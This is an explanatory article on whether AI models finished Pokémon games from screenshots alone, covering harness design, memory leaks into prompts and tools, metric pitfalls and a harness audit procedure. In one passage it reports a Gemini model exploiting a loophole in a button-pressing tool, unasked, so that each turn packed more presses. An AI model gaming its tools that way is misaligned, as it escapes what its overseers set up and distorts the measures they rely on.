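# Checking claims that AI models finished Pokémon from screenshots alone

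## The claim that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots

Anthropic released the large language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and wrote on the launch page that it "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". A harness is the program around a model that sends it observations, carries out its actions and manages its notes. Anthropic was claiming that Fable 5 played the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed to the end while a small program showed it pictures of the screen and pressed the buttons it chose.

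The claim appears in a paragraph about vision, as an example of how Fable 5 "needs less scaffolding" than earlier Claude models. Those models had struggled with the same game even when their harnesses gave them extra tools. The claim is next to a 52-second video that Anthropic titled *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*. In the caption, Anthropic describes a time-lapse of the whole game, played "using only raw game screenshots". It adds that the model had no maps, navigation aids or "extra game-state information".

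Anthropic's two passages describe what the model received during play, but not whether it already knew the game from its training.

### What Anthropic left out

qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, called the sentence and the caption "the entire public record" of the run. qingze is a pseudonymous blogger who rebuilt the experiment in July 2026 and found no first-hand statement about it from any Anthropic employee. The gaps are large:

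- Anthropic published no harness code, so an outsider cannot see what went into each message to the model.
- "Minimal" has no definition. It could cover a file of notes, a tool for enlarging part of the screen, or a page of advice on how to play. Notes alone can matter a good deal: on the same launch page Anthropic reports that a persistent file memory improved Fable 5's play at the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved that of an older model, Opus 4.8.
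- There is no count of decisions or of tokens, the units of text and image data by which Anthropic charges. The launch page lists the price ($10 per million tokens in, $50 per million out), but without a count nobody can work out what the run cost.
- The number of attempts is missing. A model that finishes on its only try has shown more than one that finishes once in thirty.
- Anthropic gave no account of human intervention: whether anyone reloaded an earlier save, changed the instructions halfway or advised the model when it got stuck.

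The 52-second video cannot fill these gaps. By qingze's estimate, a person takes about 25 hours to play through the game, so even play at human speed would have to be sped up about 1,700 times to fit. At 30 frames a second, the video can hold only 1,560 frames, too few to show most of the tens of thousands of decisions that qingze extrapolates for a full game. Even a complete recording would show only what the game displayed, not what the harness sent the model, which is what the claim is about.

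Anthropic's longer technical document on the model, the *System Card* (2026), is no more help. It runs to more than 300 pages, and its table of contents has no entry for Pokémon. The part on image tasks covers documents, floor plans, computer use, engineering models and charts, and the corrections of 11 and 25 June do not concern the game. Anthropic does give detailed test conditions in the same document when it reports a test formally. For OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates a computer by looking at its screen, it states the screen resolution, the limit of 100 steps per task and the number of runs averaged (five). Two later pages, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* and the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, add nothing about FireRed.

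### The game and its memory

Pokémon FireRed is a role-playing game that Game Freak developed for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld console, according to Bulbapedia's *Pokémon FireRed and LeafGreen Versions*. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes it as a 2004 remake; the original is Pokémon Red. The player guides a character, seen from above on a grid of square tiles, through towns, caves and buildings. The player also catches creatures, trains them in turn-based battles, wins eight badges from gym leaders and finally defeats the Elite Four and the reigning champion.

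Much of the game's difficulty lies outside the battles. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a 2026 LessWrong post about earlier Claude models playing Pokémon Red, describes several of the obstacles. In one building with many floors, the player needs a key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. An earlier Claude model spent weeks there, mostly because it ignored objects on the floor. In a mansion, switches open some barriers and close others. Just before the end, the player has to push boulders onto switches in a cave. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) list hard exploration and horizons of tens of thousands of steps among the game's challenges. The agent they trained specifically for the game completed only the initial part, as far as Cerulean City.

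Experimenters run such games in an emulator, software that runs a console game on a computer and can give other programs access to the game's memory. The game must keep a record of everything that can change, including the character's map and coordinates, each creature's health, the badges, and the contents of the bag. A real console keeps these values in memory chips, while an emulator keeps them in a block of the computer's own memory, where any program with access can look one up by its address. Reading a value this way, instead of from the picture, is called a memory read.

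A screenshot provides much less information. A Game Boy Advance screen has 240 by 160 pixels, enough for 15 by 10 map tiles, and it shows no coordinates. To tell whether a tile is floor or wall, a player has to judge by its appearance or try to walk onto it.

People routinely read the game's memory. TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns, offers a version of one FireRed run that displays internal values such as the Pokémon's stats and how many uses each move has left. Nous Research, an AI company, publishes a guide to playing Pokémon with its agent software. The guide recommends that the agent start every cycle by requesting both a screenshot and the position, health, battle status and dialogue from memory. An agent run that way may play very well, but its success isn't evidence that it could have navigated from screenshots alone.

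### How a harness turns a chat model into a player

A chat model answers one message and then stops. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that programs reach Claude through a stateless interface. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the instructions, tool descriptions and history every time. In a long game, the history soon exceeds what the model can accept at once. Anthropic describes two remedies. In compaction, the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. With a memory folder, the model writes files and rereads them when needed.

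A turn is one observation sent to the model and the one decision it returns. qingze's harness, about 800 lines of public code, is a convenient example because its author documented every part of the exchange:

1. After the last button press the harness waits until the picture stops changing, takes a screenshot and doubles its size by duplicating pixels.
2. It builds a message from exactly two blocks, the image and a piece of text. The text holds the model's own notes and a fixed line asking what to do next. A check in the code halts the run if the message contains anything else. The standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the recent turns travel with it.
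3. The model returns a short description of the scene and calls a tool. One tool presses buttons, for example up, up, A. The other replaces the notes with new text.
4. The harness passes the presses to the emulator, the game reacts, and a new screenshot opens the next turn.
5. Every 20 turns the harness asks for a summary, then discards the old history, images included, and carries on from the summary.

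One turn can contain several button presses (Fable 5 averaged 3.3 in qingze's run), so the number of turns is a poor measure of how far the character walked. No one outside Anthropic knows whether the company's own harness worked this way. qingze inferred the design from the caption and from code and articles that Anthropic had published earlier. The inference is reasonable, but a reconstruction can't show what the original harness sent.

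### What "vision-only" has to mean

A run is vision-only when the model's only information about the current game comes from unannotated screenshots and its own earlier notes. The definition includes notes because a whole playthrough does not fit into a model's input, so the model needs a record of earlier play. Read literally, "only raw game screenshots" would rule out that record.

A little notation makes the condition exact. Let p be the fixed instructions, fₜ the frame at turn t, aₜ the model's reply and xₜ the message that the harness sends. A vision-only harness satisfies

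xₜ = g(p, f₁ … fₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where g may select, crop or enlarge frames and carry the model's own words forward, and may do nothing else. The instructions p must contain no facts about the game's maps or its current state. On the way out, the harness must press the buttons named in aₜ and no others. The contents of the game's memory, mₜ, appear nowhere in the formula. It follows that two games with different memory contents but identical pictures and replies so far must produce identical messages.

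A harness breaks the condition if it prints a coordinate beside the screenshot or highlights walkable ground on the image. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* gives an example of highlighting from Pokémon Red, where human players use a special move to light up a dark tunnel. Claude didn't need the move because the harness highlighted the tiles it could walk on. That highlighting is hidden game data in the strict sense, information about the current game that the model could not have obtained from the frames it was shown. A harness also breaks the condition on the output side if it includes a navigator, a tool that computes the route for the model and moves the character to a chosen place, even if the tool never prints a number.

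Some aids break the condition without reading the game's memory. A program that recognised walls from the pixels and outlined them on the image would reveal no hidden information, but it would do part of the model's visual work. A zoom tool is harder to classify. This definition allows it because it only enlarges pixels the model already has, but qingze interprets Anthropic's phrase "with vision alone" as excluding it. I don't expect that disagreement to decide whether the claim is true, but it does affect whether the word "minimal" is accurate.

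### Input, notes and trained knowledge

A model's notes may contain information that didn't come from screenshots. In Anthropic's examples from another Pokémon run, Opus 4.6 recorded that a wall along y=16 was solid at every x from 9 to 28. A model could get those coordinates by counting tiles from one screenshot to the next, or by copying them from its harness's output. The note would look the same either way, so a checker has to trace the numbers back to the messages where they first appeared.

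Trained knowledge is what the model learned about a game before the run, for example from walkthroughs in its training data. This knowledge is inside the model, so inspecting every message xₜ would not reveal it. Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data for Fable 5, without naming sites, and there are many Pokémon guides on the internet. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says that every language model "has clearly read the walkthroughs", although it finds little sign that models know the solutions to individual puzzles. In qingze's logs, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before it received the item in the game.

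Press coverage has confused the two questions. ThePrint's *Anthropic's most powerful AI model can win a Pokémon game* (2026) said the model had no access to "maps, guides, or game-state information". Anthropic did not use the word "guides". "Only raw game screenshots" does imply that the input included no guides, but many readers will take ThePrint's wording to mean that the model had never learned from a guide, which Anthropic did not claim.

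### Reading memory to keep score

An evaluator may read the game's memory during a vision-only run to check when the model won a badge or whether it reached the end. This is more reliable than having a person watch a video. In the notation above, the evaluator computes a score sₜ from the memory mₜ and writes it to a file. The vision-only claim still holds as long as sₜ never enters g and never changes which buttons the harness presses.

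Small conveniences can turn scoring access to the game's memory into player access. A harness might add a note that the model has left a building. It might reload an earlier save whenever memory shows that a battle is going badly, which spares the model the consequences of its mistakes. It might use a value in memory to detect when a dialogue has finished and only then take the screenshot, so the model can infer from each new picture that the game is ready for input. A person watching the coordinates on a second screen can also pass information to the model by giving it advice. The safest arrangement is to run the scorer as a separate program whose file the harness cannot open.

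Memory-reading code in a harness is therefore no refutation by itself. What counts is where the value goes next.

### Sight, recall or tools

AI systems can finish a Pokémon game with very different kinds of help. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports on a system that finished Pokémon Red in under a week by picking from a list of choices, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Whoever supplied that list therefore did part of the playing. *Research Notes*, an account of running three language models on a basic harness from Anthropic's David Hershey, describes such scaffolding as a way to "paper over" a model's weaknesses, including its lack of long-term context.

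Tools can greatly change a result even when the model stays the same. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, on writing code to rebuild a three-dimensional object from pictures of it. Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without programming tools and 0.650 with them, where 1 is a perfect match. FireRed is a different task, so these scores can't be used to estimate how much a navigator would help there, but they are a reason to check the "vision-only" claim before crediting the model with the whole result.

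A player can also rely on memory instead of sight, and the more it knows about the route in advance, the less information it needs from each screenshot. In *Can you beat Pokemon FireRed while blind and deaf?*, MartSnack (2022) set out to construct a sequence of button presses that would complete the game without picture or sound. That took elaborate planning by someone who knew the game thoroughly, and no one has suggested that Fable 5 played from a fixed list.

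Anthropic offered the run as an example of the model's vision. If its description of the harness is accurate, the engineer's tools don't explain the result. That leaves the model's vision and its memory of the game, and we can't tell from the finished game how much each contributed. Someone who wants the model to operate an unfamiliar program from its screen needs to know this, because the model would have less memory to rely on.

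## What the public Pokémon runs gave their models

Anthropic's FireRed claim compares Fable 5 with earlier Claude models, which struggled with Pokémon despite having more help. Those models played on public livestreams, and models from Google and OpenAI soon did too. The harness developers have described much of what the models received. No model that finished a game on these streams used plain screenshots alone.

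### Claude Plays Pokémon

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in mid-2024. The public stream opened in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Hershey told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to give the model as little preparation and guidance as possible. But Claude read pixel art badly, so the harness drew an overlay on the picture to help it understand the game world. Hershey also let Claude read the game's memory, so that misreading the screen would confuse it less.

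The harness sent text from the game's memory alongside the screenshot, marked walkable tiles, and included a navigator. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, according to qingze. Hershey chose not to program a path through the whole game because he thought that would test only how well Claude follows instructions. From its training, the model already knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which a player has to beat them.

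The next four Claude models got no further in the story, but Claude Opus 4.5 did, after several changes to the harness. Hershey removed some prompts tailored to the game, which made the test harder. He also made one maze easier, where floor tiles spin the character along until something stops it. The harness now labelled those tiles as obstructions and waited for the spinning to end before it took a screenshot.

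The models still struggled with the rest of the game despite having hidden game data. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 turns in the building with the key on the floor, even though the harness put a small text label on such objects. It then spent 112,000 turns in the mansion with the switches. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was much faster and reached Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 turns. It stayed there for months because it could not reliably find the floor switches it had to push boulders onto.

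Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. For this run, Hershey had added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for storing screenshots as visual reminders. He also let the model queue more button presses in one turn. The setup no longer included hints about how to interpret the picture, some of the general advice on playing, or a second copy of Claude that had criticised the player's decisions. Opus 4.7 saw the boulder switches without using the zoom tool, which is fair evidence of better vision. But it still played with walkable tiles marked for it, so its victory cannot show that a Claude model of that generation could have navigated from plain screenshots.

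### Gemini on Blue and later games

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built a similar stream for Google's Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, the companion version of Red, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Google's Gemini Team (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, described the harness in an appendix. The model received a good deal more than Claude did:

- A selection of values from the game's memory, which the harness partly overlaid on the screenshot.
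- A text map of every tile the character had explored, with coordinates, a count of visits, and the type of ground, which the harness took from memory. The map also marked the exits to other areas.
- Instructions that explained how the harness translated the picture into text, with a few general tips.
- Criticism from a second instance of Gemini, which reviewed the same information every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations.
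- Two more instances of Gemini as specialists, one for finding routes and one for boulder puzzles.

The map covered only the ground Gemini had explored, so it still had to explore new areas itself. In places it had already visited, it no longer needed to judge from the picture whether a tile was water, grass or a tree it could cut down. The route-finder was also a language model, not a conventional program that computes the shortest path. Its instructions were to simulate a path-finding algorithm and check the result against the map, so part of the navigation was still Gemini's own reasoning.

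The Gemini Team was impressed that the model seemed able to solve long mazes and boulder puzzles from text descriptions alone. That is an achievement in reasoning, but the run provides very little evidence about vision because the model received the hardest spatial problems as text.

The first playthrough took 813 hours, and Zhang was still developing the harness as it ran. He added the boulder specialist after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others. Once the harness was final, a second playthrough took 406.5 hours. Both runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the finished harness probably accounts for much of the difference.

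A harness can also make the game harder for a model. On one sloping road, the character rolls south whenever nothing blocks it. Zhang's harness put delays between button presses, which turned two tiles on that road into traps. An ordinary player could have escaped by pressing buttons quickly, but Gemini had to find another way out.

Zhang weakened the harness in later runs. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Harness* that Gemini models finished Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a ROM hack (a fan-made modification of a commercial game), in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November. From Yellow Legacy onward, the harness had no hand-written specialists, but the model could run code, edit a notepad and define its own helpers. In early 2026 a Gemini model finished Blue again, this time without the minimap, the ready-made specialists or the precomputed data on walkable tiles, though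 it could still write Python scripts to find paths. Of the Gemini runs, this one came closest to Anthropic's description of the FireRed run, and its harness was roughly comparable to Claude's.

A run may fairly be called "minimal" and still not meet the definition of vision-only. In the experiments that Karten and colleagues ran alongside the livestreams, the most basic harness had no memory, specialists or walkthrough, but it sent a text map of the visible tiles with every frame. They argue that a human player could read the same information off the screen, which may be true for most tiles. But the map comes from the game's state, so a model that uses it does not have to identify those tiles from the image.

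### GPT-5 on Red

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 2025 after 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the company's earlier model o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5 worked from screenshots, but it also had a minimap. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes the map as a simplified view that showed the model where it was and helped it remember places.

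A minimap is compatible with a screenshots-only claim if the model draws it from earlier frames, since it is then a form of notes. It is a coordinate leak if the harness fills it in from the game's memory, because the model then receives hidden data about position or walkable ground. People watching a stream may not be able to tell which kind they are seeing.

GPT-5 took almost two thirds fewer steps than o3. We can credit the newer model with the whole reduction only if both models had the same help and steps were counted the same way in both runs. A later model, GPT-5.1, finished the longer Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, again with a minimap.

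### Jev and declared memory access

In September 2026, Christian Mathiesen, who works at the software company Frigade, had Jev, an AI decision model that is not a language model, play Pokémon Red to the end. He said openly that the run made full use of the game's memory. This is the run that Downing reported, in which Jev picked from prepared choices and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. A panel on the livestream shows each decision with the odds Jev gave it.

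The run took 16,150 decisions and cost $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent per decision. The cost was low partly because other software read the game's memory, computed the character's paths and followed a preset guide to the order of events.

Mathiesen is open about all of this in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, which links to the source code and has a character from the game explain that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line leads into an advertisement for Frigade's assistant, which guides people through software, so the company gains from stressing how much a guide matters. Even so, it is a plain statement about the run, and it makes Jev look less capable.

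Unlike the better-known runs, Jev also offers a comparison with the help removed. The model finished the game when it chose from prepared options, but when it had to choose single buttons, it never found its way out of the first town. This is little evidence about Fable 5, which is a far larger and more general model, but it shows that "beat Pokémon Red" can describe a system in which the supposed player could not leave the starting area without help.

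### The runs side by side

| Run | Game | Picture | Memory-derived text | Map or navigator | Helper models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 (2025–26) | Red | Screenshot with overlay | Yes | Walkable tiles marked; navigator | A Claude critic, later removed | Unfinished; the last two models reached Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Red | Screenshot with overlay; zoom and stored screenshots | Yes | Walkable tiles marked; navigator | None | Finished in May 2026 |
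| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run (2025) | Blue | Screenshot with overlay | Yes | Map of explored tiles | Critic, route-finder, boulder specialist | Finished in 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run (2025) | Blue | Screenshot with overlay | Yes | Map of explored tiles | Critic, route-finder, boulder specialist | Finished in 406.5 hours |
| Gemini with a weaker harness (2026) | Blue | Screenshot | Less than in 2025 | No minimap; the model could write its own path-finding scripts | No ready-made specialists | Finished |
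| GPT-5 (2025) | Red | Screenshot | Unclear from the stream | Minimap | None known | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Jev (2026) | Red | A list of choices instead | Yes | Path-finding program and preset guide | Claude Opus 5 as coach | Finished in 16,150 decisions |

### Why steps and hours do not compare

News reports often rank models by the last column. TechRadar called GPT-5's result a world record and described the 6,470 steps as ones the game's main character had to take. On these streams, however, a step usually means one turn, and the character may walk a long way in a turn or not move at all.

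A developer can reduce the number of turns in a run without changing the total number of button presses by letting the model make more presses per turn. In early 2025, Claude typically wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then pressed one button. Fable 5 later averaged 3.3 presses per turn, so 1,000 of its turns contain as many presses as 3,300 single-press turns. A navigator makes the difference larger, because one call to it can move the character across a whole map.

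This problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The new harness let Opus 4.7 press A several times in one turn during dialogues and menus, while earlier models needed a turn for each press. This saved turns whenever a character spoke and let Opus 4.7 run away from random battles more quickly. At least one regular viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 would do worse than Opus 4.6 if they were compared by button presses.

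The change may also have improved the model's play. In Victory Road, random battles keep interrupting the boulder puzzles, so using fewer turns per battle keeps more of the puzzle in the model's limited history. Nobody has published a full playthrough by an older Claude model on the newer harness, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness. Regardless of how turns are counted, Opus 4.7 finished a game that no earlier Claude model had finished.

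Models can also change how much happens in a turn, the unit used to measure their runs. Karten and colleagues describe how, during the later Gemini runs, the model found a loophole in a tool that pressed buttons automatically and, without being asked, built a general routine for entering whole sequences. After that, a turn could contain more button presses.

Hours are also a flawed measure, because they depend on how long a model thinks, how busy the company's servers are and how long the harness waits between presses. The Gemini Team prefers hours for comparing its own models on one harness, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash acts faster but needs more actions to make progress. Across different harnesses, comparisons in turns and hours can differ. Gemini's first run on Blue took 106,505 turns in 813 hours, or about 131 turns an hour, while GPT-5.1 took about 88 turns an hour on Crystal.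 GPT-5.1's run was 11 times shorter in turns but only 7.5 times shorter in hours. The two runs were also on different games, and one of the harnesses changed along the way.

Button presses are a better unit because a press does the same thing to the game however the harness packages it. Karten and colleagues use them as their main measure. Their comparisons also use fixed lists of milestones and at least three runs for each condition, which no livestream has offered. But a count of presses doesn't show what information the model had, and a player with a map will press fewer buttons than an equally good player without one.

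The same experiments suggest that an outsider can't correct a published result by subtracting a standard amount for a better harness, because the effect depends on the model. On Pokémon Emerald, the largest of three Gemini 3 models reached 98% of 31 milestones with the basic interface, at a median cost of $215. When it could also keep rewriting its own instructions and tools during play, it reached all of them for $130. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the basic interface and only 3% to 13% with the additional machinery.

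### What a livestream can show

A long public stream is still useful evidence because it shows how far the model got, in what order it did things and where it got stuck. Viewers who watch for weeks would probably notice if a model skipped a dungeon or suddenly jumped ahead. They can't check for this in Anthropic's 52-second time-lapse of FireRed.

Most of these streams also display the model's reasoning, which can contain clues about the data it receives. Engadget quotes Claude saying it met a wild creature "while trying to navigate to (24,24)". Pokémon Red shows no coordinates on its screen, so their appearance in the reasoning is a good reason to suspect that the model received data from the game's memory. Hershey had given Claude that access. A lack of coordinates in the reasoning is weaker evidence that a model had no memory access, because a model can use coordinates without mentioning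 them.

The reasoning can also reveal knowledge from training. Gemini used knowledge from its training that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side, which the character has to cut down. This helped its first run get further than early Claude models had. Inspecting the harness would not have revealed this knowledge, because the harness didn't supply it.

Some viewers concluded that Opus 4.6 could not see the switches in Victory Road. Another regular viewer reports that the model often noticed an odd-looking tile, wondered what it was, and then dismissed it as decoration, which would make the failure mainly one of reasoning. Viewers could not debate this without the visible text, because the character's movements would look the same in both cases.

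Slow and clumsy play is poor evidence that a run is vision-only. Claude stalled for weeks while it was receiving text from the game's memory and a picture with walkable tiles marked. A long stall does suggest that the model has no complete route to follow, but the model may still be receiving other information.

A stream, like any recording of the game, doesn't show the full request that the harness sends to the model. The model may get a different picture from the one viewers see, or the same picture with additional text. In *Show HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, early viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon tried to work out what Claude was receiving. One believed that the harness streamed the game's memory directly to the model. Another pointed out that the stream displayed live data about Claude's creatures, which had to come from somewhere.

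That was a good reason to think some program was reading the memory, but it couldn't show whether the values went to Claude or only to the display. The GPT-5 stream raises the same question, since it has a window listing the items and creatures the player holds. To answer it, viewers on Hacker News had to consult an explanatory page linked from the stream.

A livestream may also not show help from people. Karten and colleagues say that during the Gemini runs, humans watched the livestream and rewrote the model's instructions and basic tools by hand. Their changes could reflect where they had seen the model fail. Viewers would see the model improve without seeing the new instructions. Only a run log, the saved record of everything sent to the model and everything it returned, would show what changed and when.

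### Play from the screen alone since June 2026

As of early December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have documented a complete vision-only Pokémon run. The closest independent test is qingze's repetition of the FireRed run. The label "vision-only" is not reliable on its own, since qingze found that some public harnesses advertised as seeing only the screen also read coordinates from the game's memory.

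The closest academic comparison that qingze could find is VideoGameBench, which gives models raw screenshots and has them press buttons in real time. The best models completed 0.48% of its games, and scores on Pokémon Crystal ranged from 0 to 0.9%. These results are only weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because they come from earlier models and the game keeps running while the model thinks. A harness that waits for the model's answer removes this time pressure without giving the model any information.

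*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a newer test bed, uses strict conditions for much shorter tasks. It includes 500 tasks in ten Game Boy games, such as walking somewhere, interacting with something or fighting. The model sees unaltered frames and can only press the console's buttons. A high score would be good evidence that a model can read this kind of screen, but it wouldn't show whether the model could keep track of its progress through tens of thousands of decisions.

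Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that an agent from a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a different kind of game from Pokémon, using screen pixels. The agent played with a keyboard and mouse and had no access to the game's code or memory. It took 23.7 hours, compared with about 27.3 hours for the average human player.

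Lumine 2 makes it more plausible that an AI system can finish a long game by looking at the screen. But it isn't evidence about what Anthropic's harness sent to Fable 5, and its training was very different. The team trained it on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games, so judging how it would handle an unfamiliar game requires checking which games those were. The team has released the training data, the model's weights and the software that runs it, so outsiders can check this and try to repeat the run.

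## Inspecting a harness for coordinates and memory reads

Anyone who has the harness's code and a copy of the messages it sends can look up what the model receives, whereas viewers of a livestream have to guess. An auditor lists every place where the program reads anything from the game other than the picture, then traces each value to find out whether it is saved to a score file or sent to the model.

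### What counts as a leak

Almost every harness sends the model something besides frames, so auditors need to define leakage before they start. The most explicit definition comes from robotics, where an AI system that controls a simulated arm could cheat by reading the objects' positions from the simulator. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as privileged data that reaches either the text a model sees during a run or the code the system executes. This includes objects' positions, the thresholds that decide success, and any number that a developer tuned against the simulator's true values. It does not include camera images, the robot's readings of its own joints, or the final signal that the task has succeeded.

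Two of these exemptions need care in Pokémon. A robot has sensors in its joints, so a program that reports its arm's position reveals no hidden information. FireRed doesn't display coordinates, so the character's coordinates are hidden game data. The success signal is harmless only when the game itself displays it. The game shows a new badge on the screen, but a message that an errand is unfinished may reveal something the screen doesn't show.

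For Pokémon, the most useful part of the definition is the reference to executed code, because it covers navigators, the tools that walk the character. A navigator may use the map on every call even if the model never sees the map.

*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses memory reads only for scoring. The benchmark has 114 tasks in the three-dimensional game Pokémon Legends: Z-A, and the agent receives only colour images. A separate program scans the game's memory to check whether the agent has completed the task. Neither the agent nor the programs that revise its instructions between attempts receive the scanner's readings.

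Even with this arrangement, information from the game's memory influences the agent indirectly. Half of each attempt's score depends on success, which the scanner verifies, and the scores train a predictor that helps choose the instructions for the next attempt. No coordinate reaches the agent this way, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method openly. But a developer who ran FireRed several times and used memory-based scores to decide which instructions to keep would be influencing the agent in the same way, and the messages in the final run wouldn't show it.

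### How hidden data reaches the model

The simplest way for a harness to pass memory data to a model is as text. In *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Hershey published a small starter version of his harness for Pokémon Red. One file controls the emulator, PyBoy. Another, memory_reader.py, extracts the game state from the emulator's memory, and the agent's main file sends that state to Claude along with the screenshot. According to qingze, the text contains money, badges, coordinates and the party (the creatures the player carries).

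Hershey explains the starter's memory reading on the project's front page. The starter is simpler than the harness on his livestream. Anthropic has not said that the FireRed run used either one, so the starter's memory reader is not evidence against the claim about Fable 5.

The starter also takes dialogue from the screen buffer, the part of memory where the game prepares what it will draw. The same words are usually visible on the screen, but the model no longer has to read them from the picture. Other harnesses run character-recognition software on the picture, which avoids reading memory but still does some of the model's visual work. An auditor who finds dialogue in a message has to check where the text came from. The auditor also has to check when it was captured, because memory can hold a whole sentence before the game has finished printing it.

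Marks on the image are easier to miss because an annotated screenshot is still an ordinary picture file. The post *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a harness that began as a copy of Hershey's and at first drew coloured squares on the screenshot. Its developer later replaced the squares with words such as "Impassable" and "Explored", and found that models did better with "CHECK HERE" written on every unexplored tile.

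The same harness sent a code-generated text map that labeled each tile with its distance in moves. These distances provide more information than marks showing which tiles are walkable. For example, a 14 on a tile two squares to the right means that the direct path is blocked and the detour takes 14 moves. The developer later replaced the map with a plain list of coordinates, which worked better.

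Tool replies can also leak game state. A tool that presses "up" and returns "moved to (12, 7)" reveals the character's position even if the prompt and screenshot contain no coordinates. MCP Directory, a catalogue of tools for AI agents, lists a Pokémon Red agent whose navigator runs until the character arrives, meets a battle or gets stuck. Whichever result the tool returns, the agent learns something about the terrain or the route that it did not have to see.

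Some harnesses send hidden game data to a helper model and pass only its advice to the model playing the game. The critic in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* had instructions to almost always trust data from the game's memory and to mostly distrust its own vision. A search for coordinates would miss advice such as "the exit is to the north-east" because it contains no numbers. An audit therefore has to cover every model in the system and anyone who can send them messages.

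Notes and summaries can preserve a leak after its source is gone. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, a follow-up by Hu (qingze), shows how long an entry can survive. In July 2026, Hu had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, play FireRed. The model delivered a parcel and noted the delivery, but 16 minutes later it lost that line while rewriting its notes and put the finished errand back on its list. It then spent about 470 turns on the errand.

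In that case, the error came from the model itself, not from a leak. But a coordinate that a tool returned once, early in a run, could stay in the model's notes just as long. If the developer then removed the tool, every later message would contain only a screenshot and the model's own notes, and a spot check of the last thousand turns would find nothing wrong.

The audit has to start at the first turn and check that the model's notes were empty. In a separate session on Pokémon Crystal, qingze's harness kept the model's notes when the game restarted, so later attempts began with knowledge from earlier ones. Keeping notes is legitimate if the developer discloses it, but it makes the second attempt easier than a fresh start.

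### A navigator beside a clean screenshot

Suppose a FireRed harness sends the model an unmarked screenshot and a prompt with no coordinates. It also offers one extra tool. The model names a tile on the screen, and the tool either walks the character there or returns "blocked". A person who checked only the prompt and the screenshot would call the harness vision-only.

At 16 pixels to a tile, the screen holds 15 columns and 10 rows, or 150 tiles. Let W be the set of visible tiles that the character can reach, which the harness works out from the game's memory. For the tile in column i and row j, the tool's answer is

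r(i, j) = 1 if the tile is in W, and 0 if it is not.

Each call tells the model whether the character can reach a particular tile. The screen shows 150 tiles, including the one the character is standing on, so 149 such answers would tell the model which tiles it can reach without its having recognised a single wall. A rejected request leaves the character in place, so the model can keep testing the same screen, but an accepted one moves the character and usually scrolls the view. One step north reveals a new row of 15 tiles, which the model can also test.

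How much an answer is worth depends on what the model could already see. If the picture leads it to give a tile probability p of being reachable, the answer provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.95 that is about 0.29 bits. A model that cannot tell floor from wall at all has p = 0.5 and gains a full bit. The tool thus helps most when the model's vision is worst, which is awkward in a test of vision.

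A player without a navigator can also find walls by walking into them. The vision-only condition allows this because the next screenshot shows that the character has not moved. But each button press tests only the next tile in one direction, while the navigator can check for walls even in the far corner of the screen and then work out the route.

Deleting the word "blocked" would not solve the problem, because the model would still see that the character had stayed put and the tool would still choose paths from the game's memory. A developer could remove the hidden data by building the navigator's map from tiles the model identified in earlier pictures. The tool would still plan routes for the model, so the harness would not be fully vision-only.

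### The audit in order

A full audit has four steps, and the order matters because each one depends on the list that the previous step produced.

1. List every memory read. PyBoy's documentation shows how short one can be: `pyboy.memory[0xC345]` takes a value from memory, while `pyboy.screen.image` takes the picture. A text search finds both. The search has to include any separate program that the harness contacts. In the setup that Nous Research describes, the agent asks a server for `/state` and gets position and health back, so an auditor who searched only the agent's own files might find no memory read. Map files that someone extracted from the game cartridge belong on the list too. They contain the same facts about walls and doors, and a program can use them without touching the emulator's memory.
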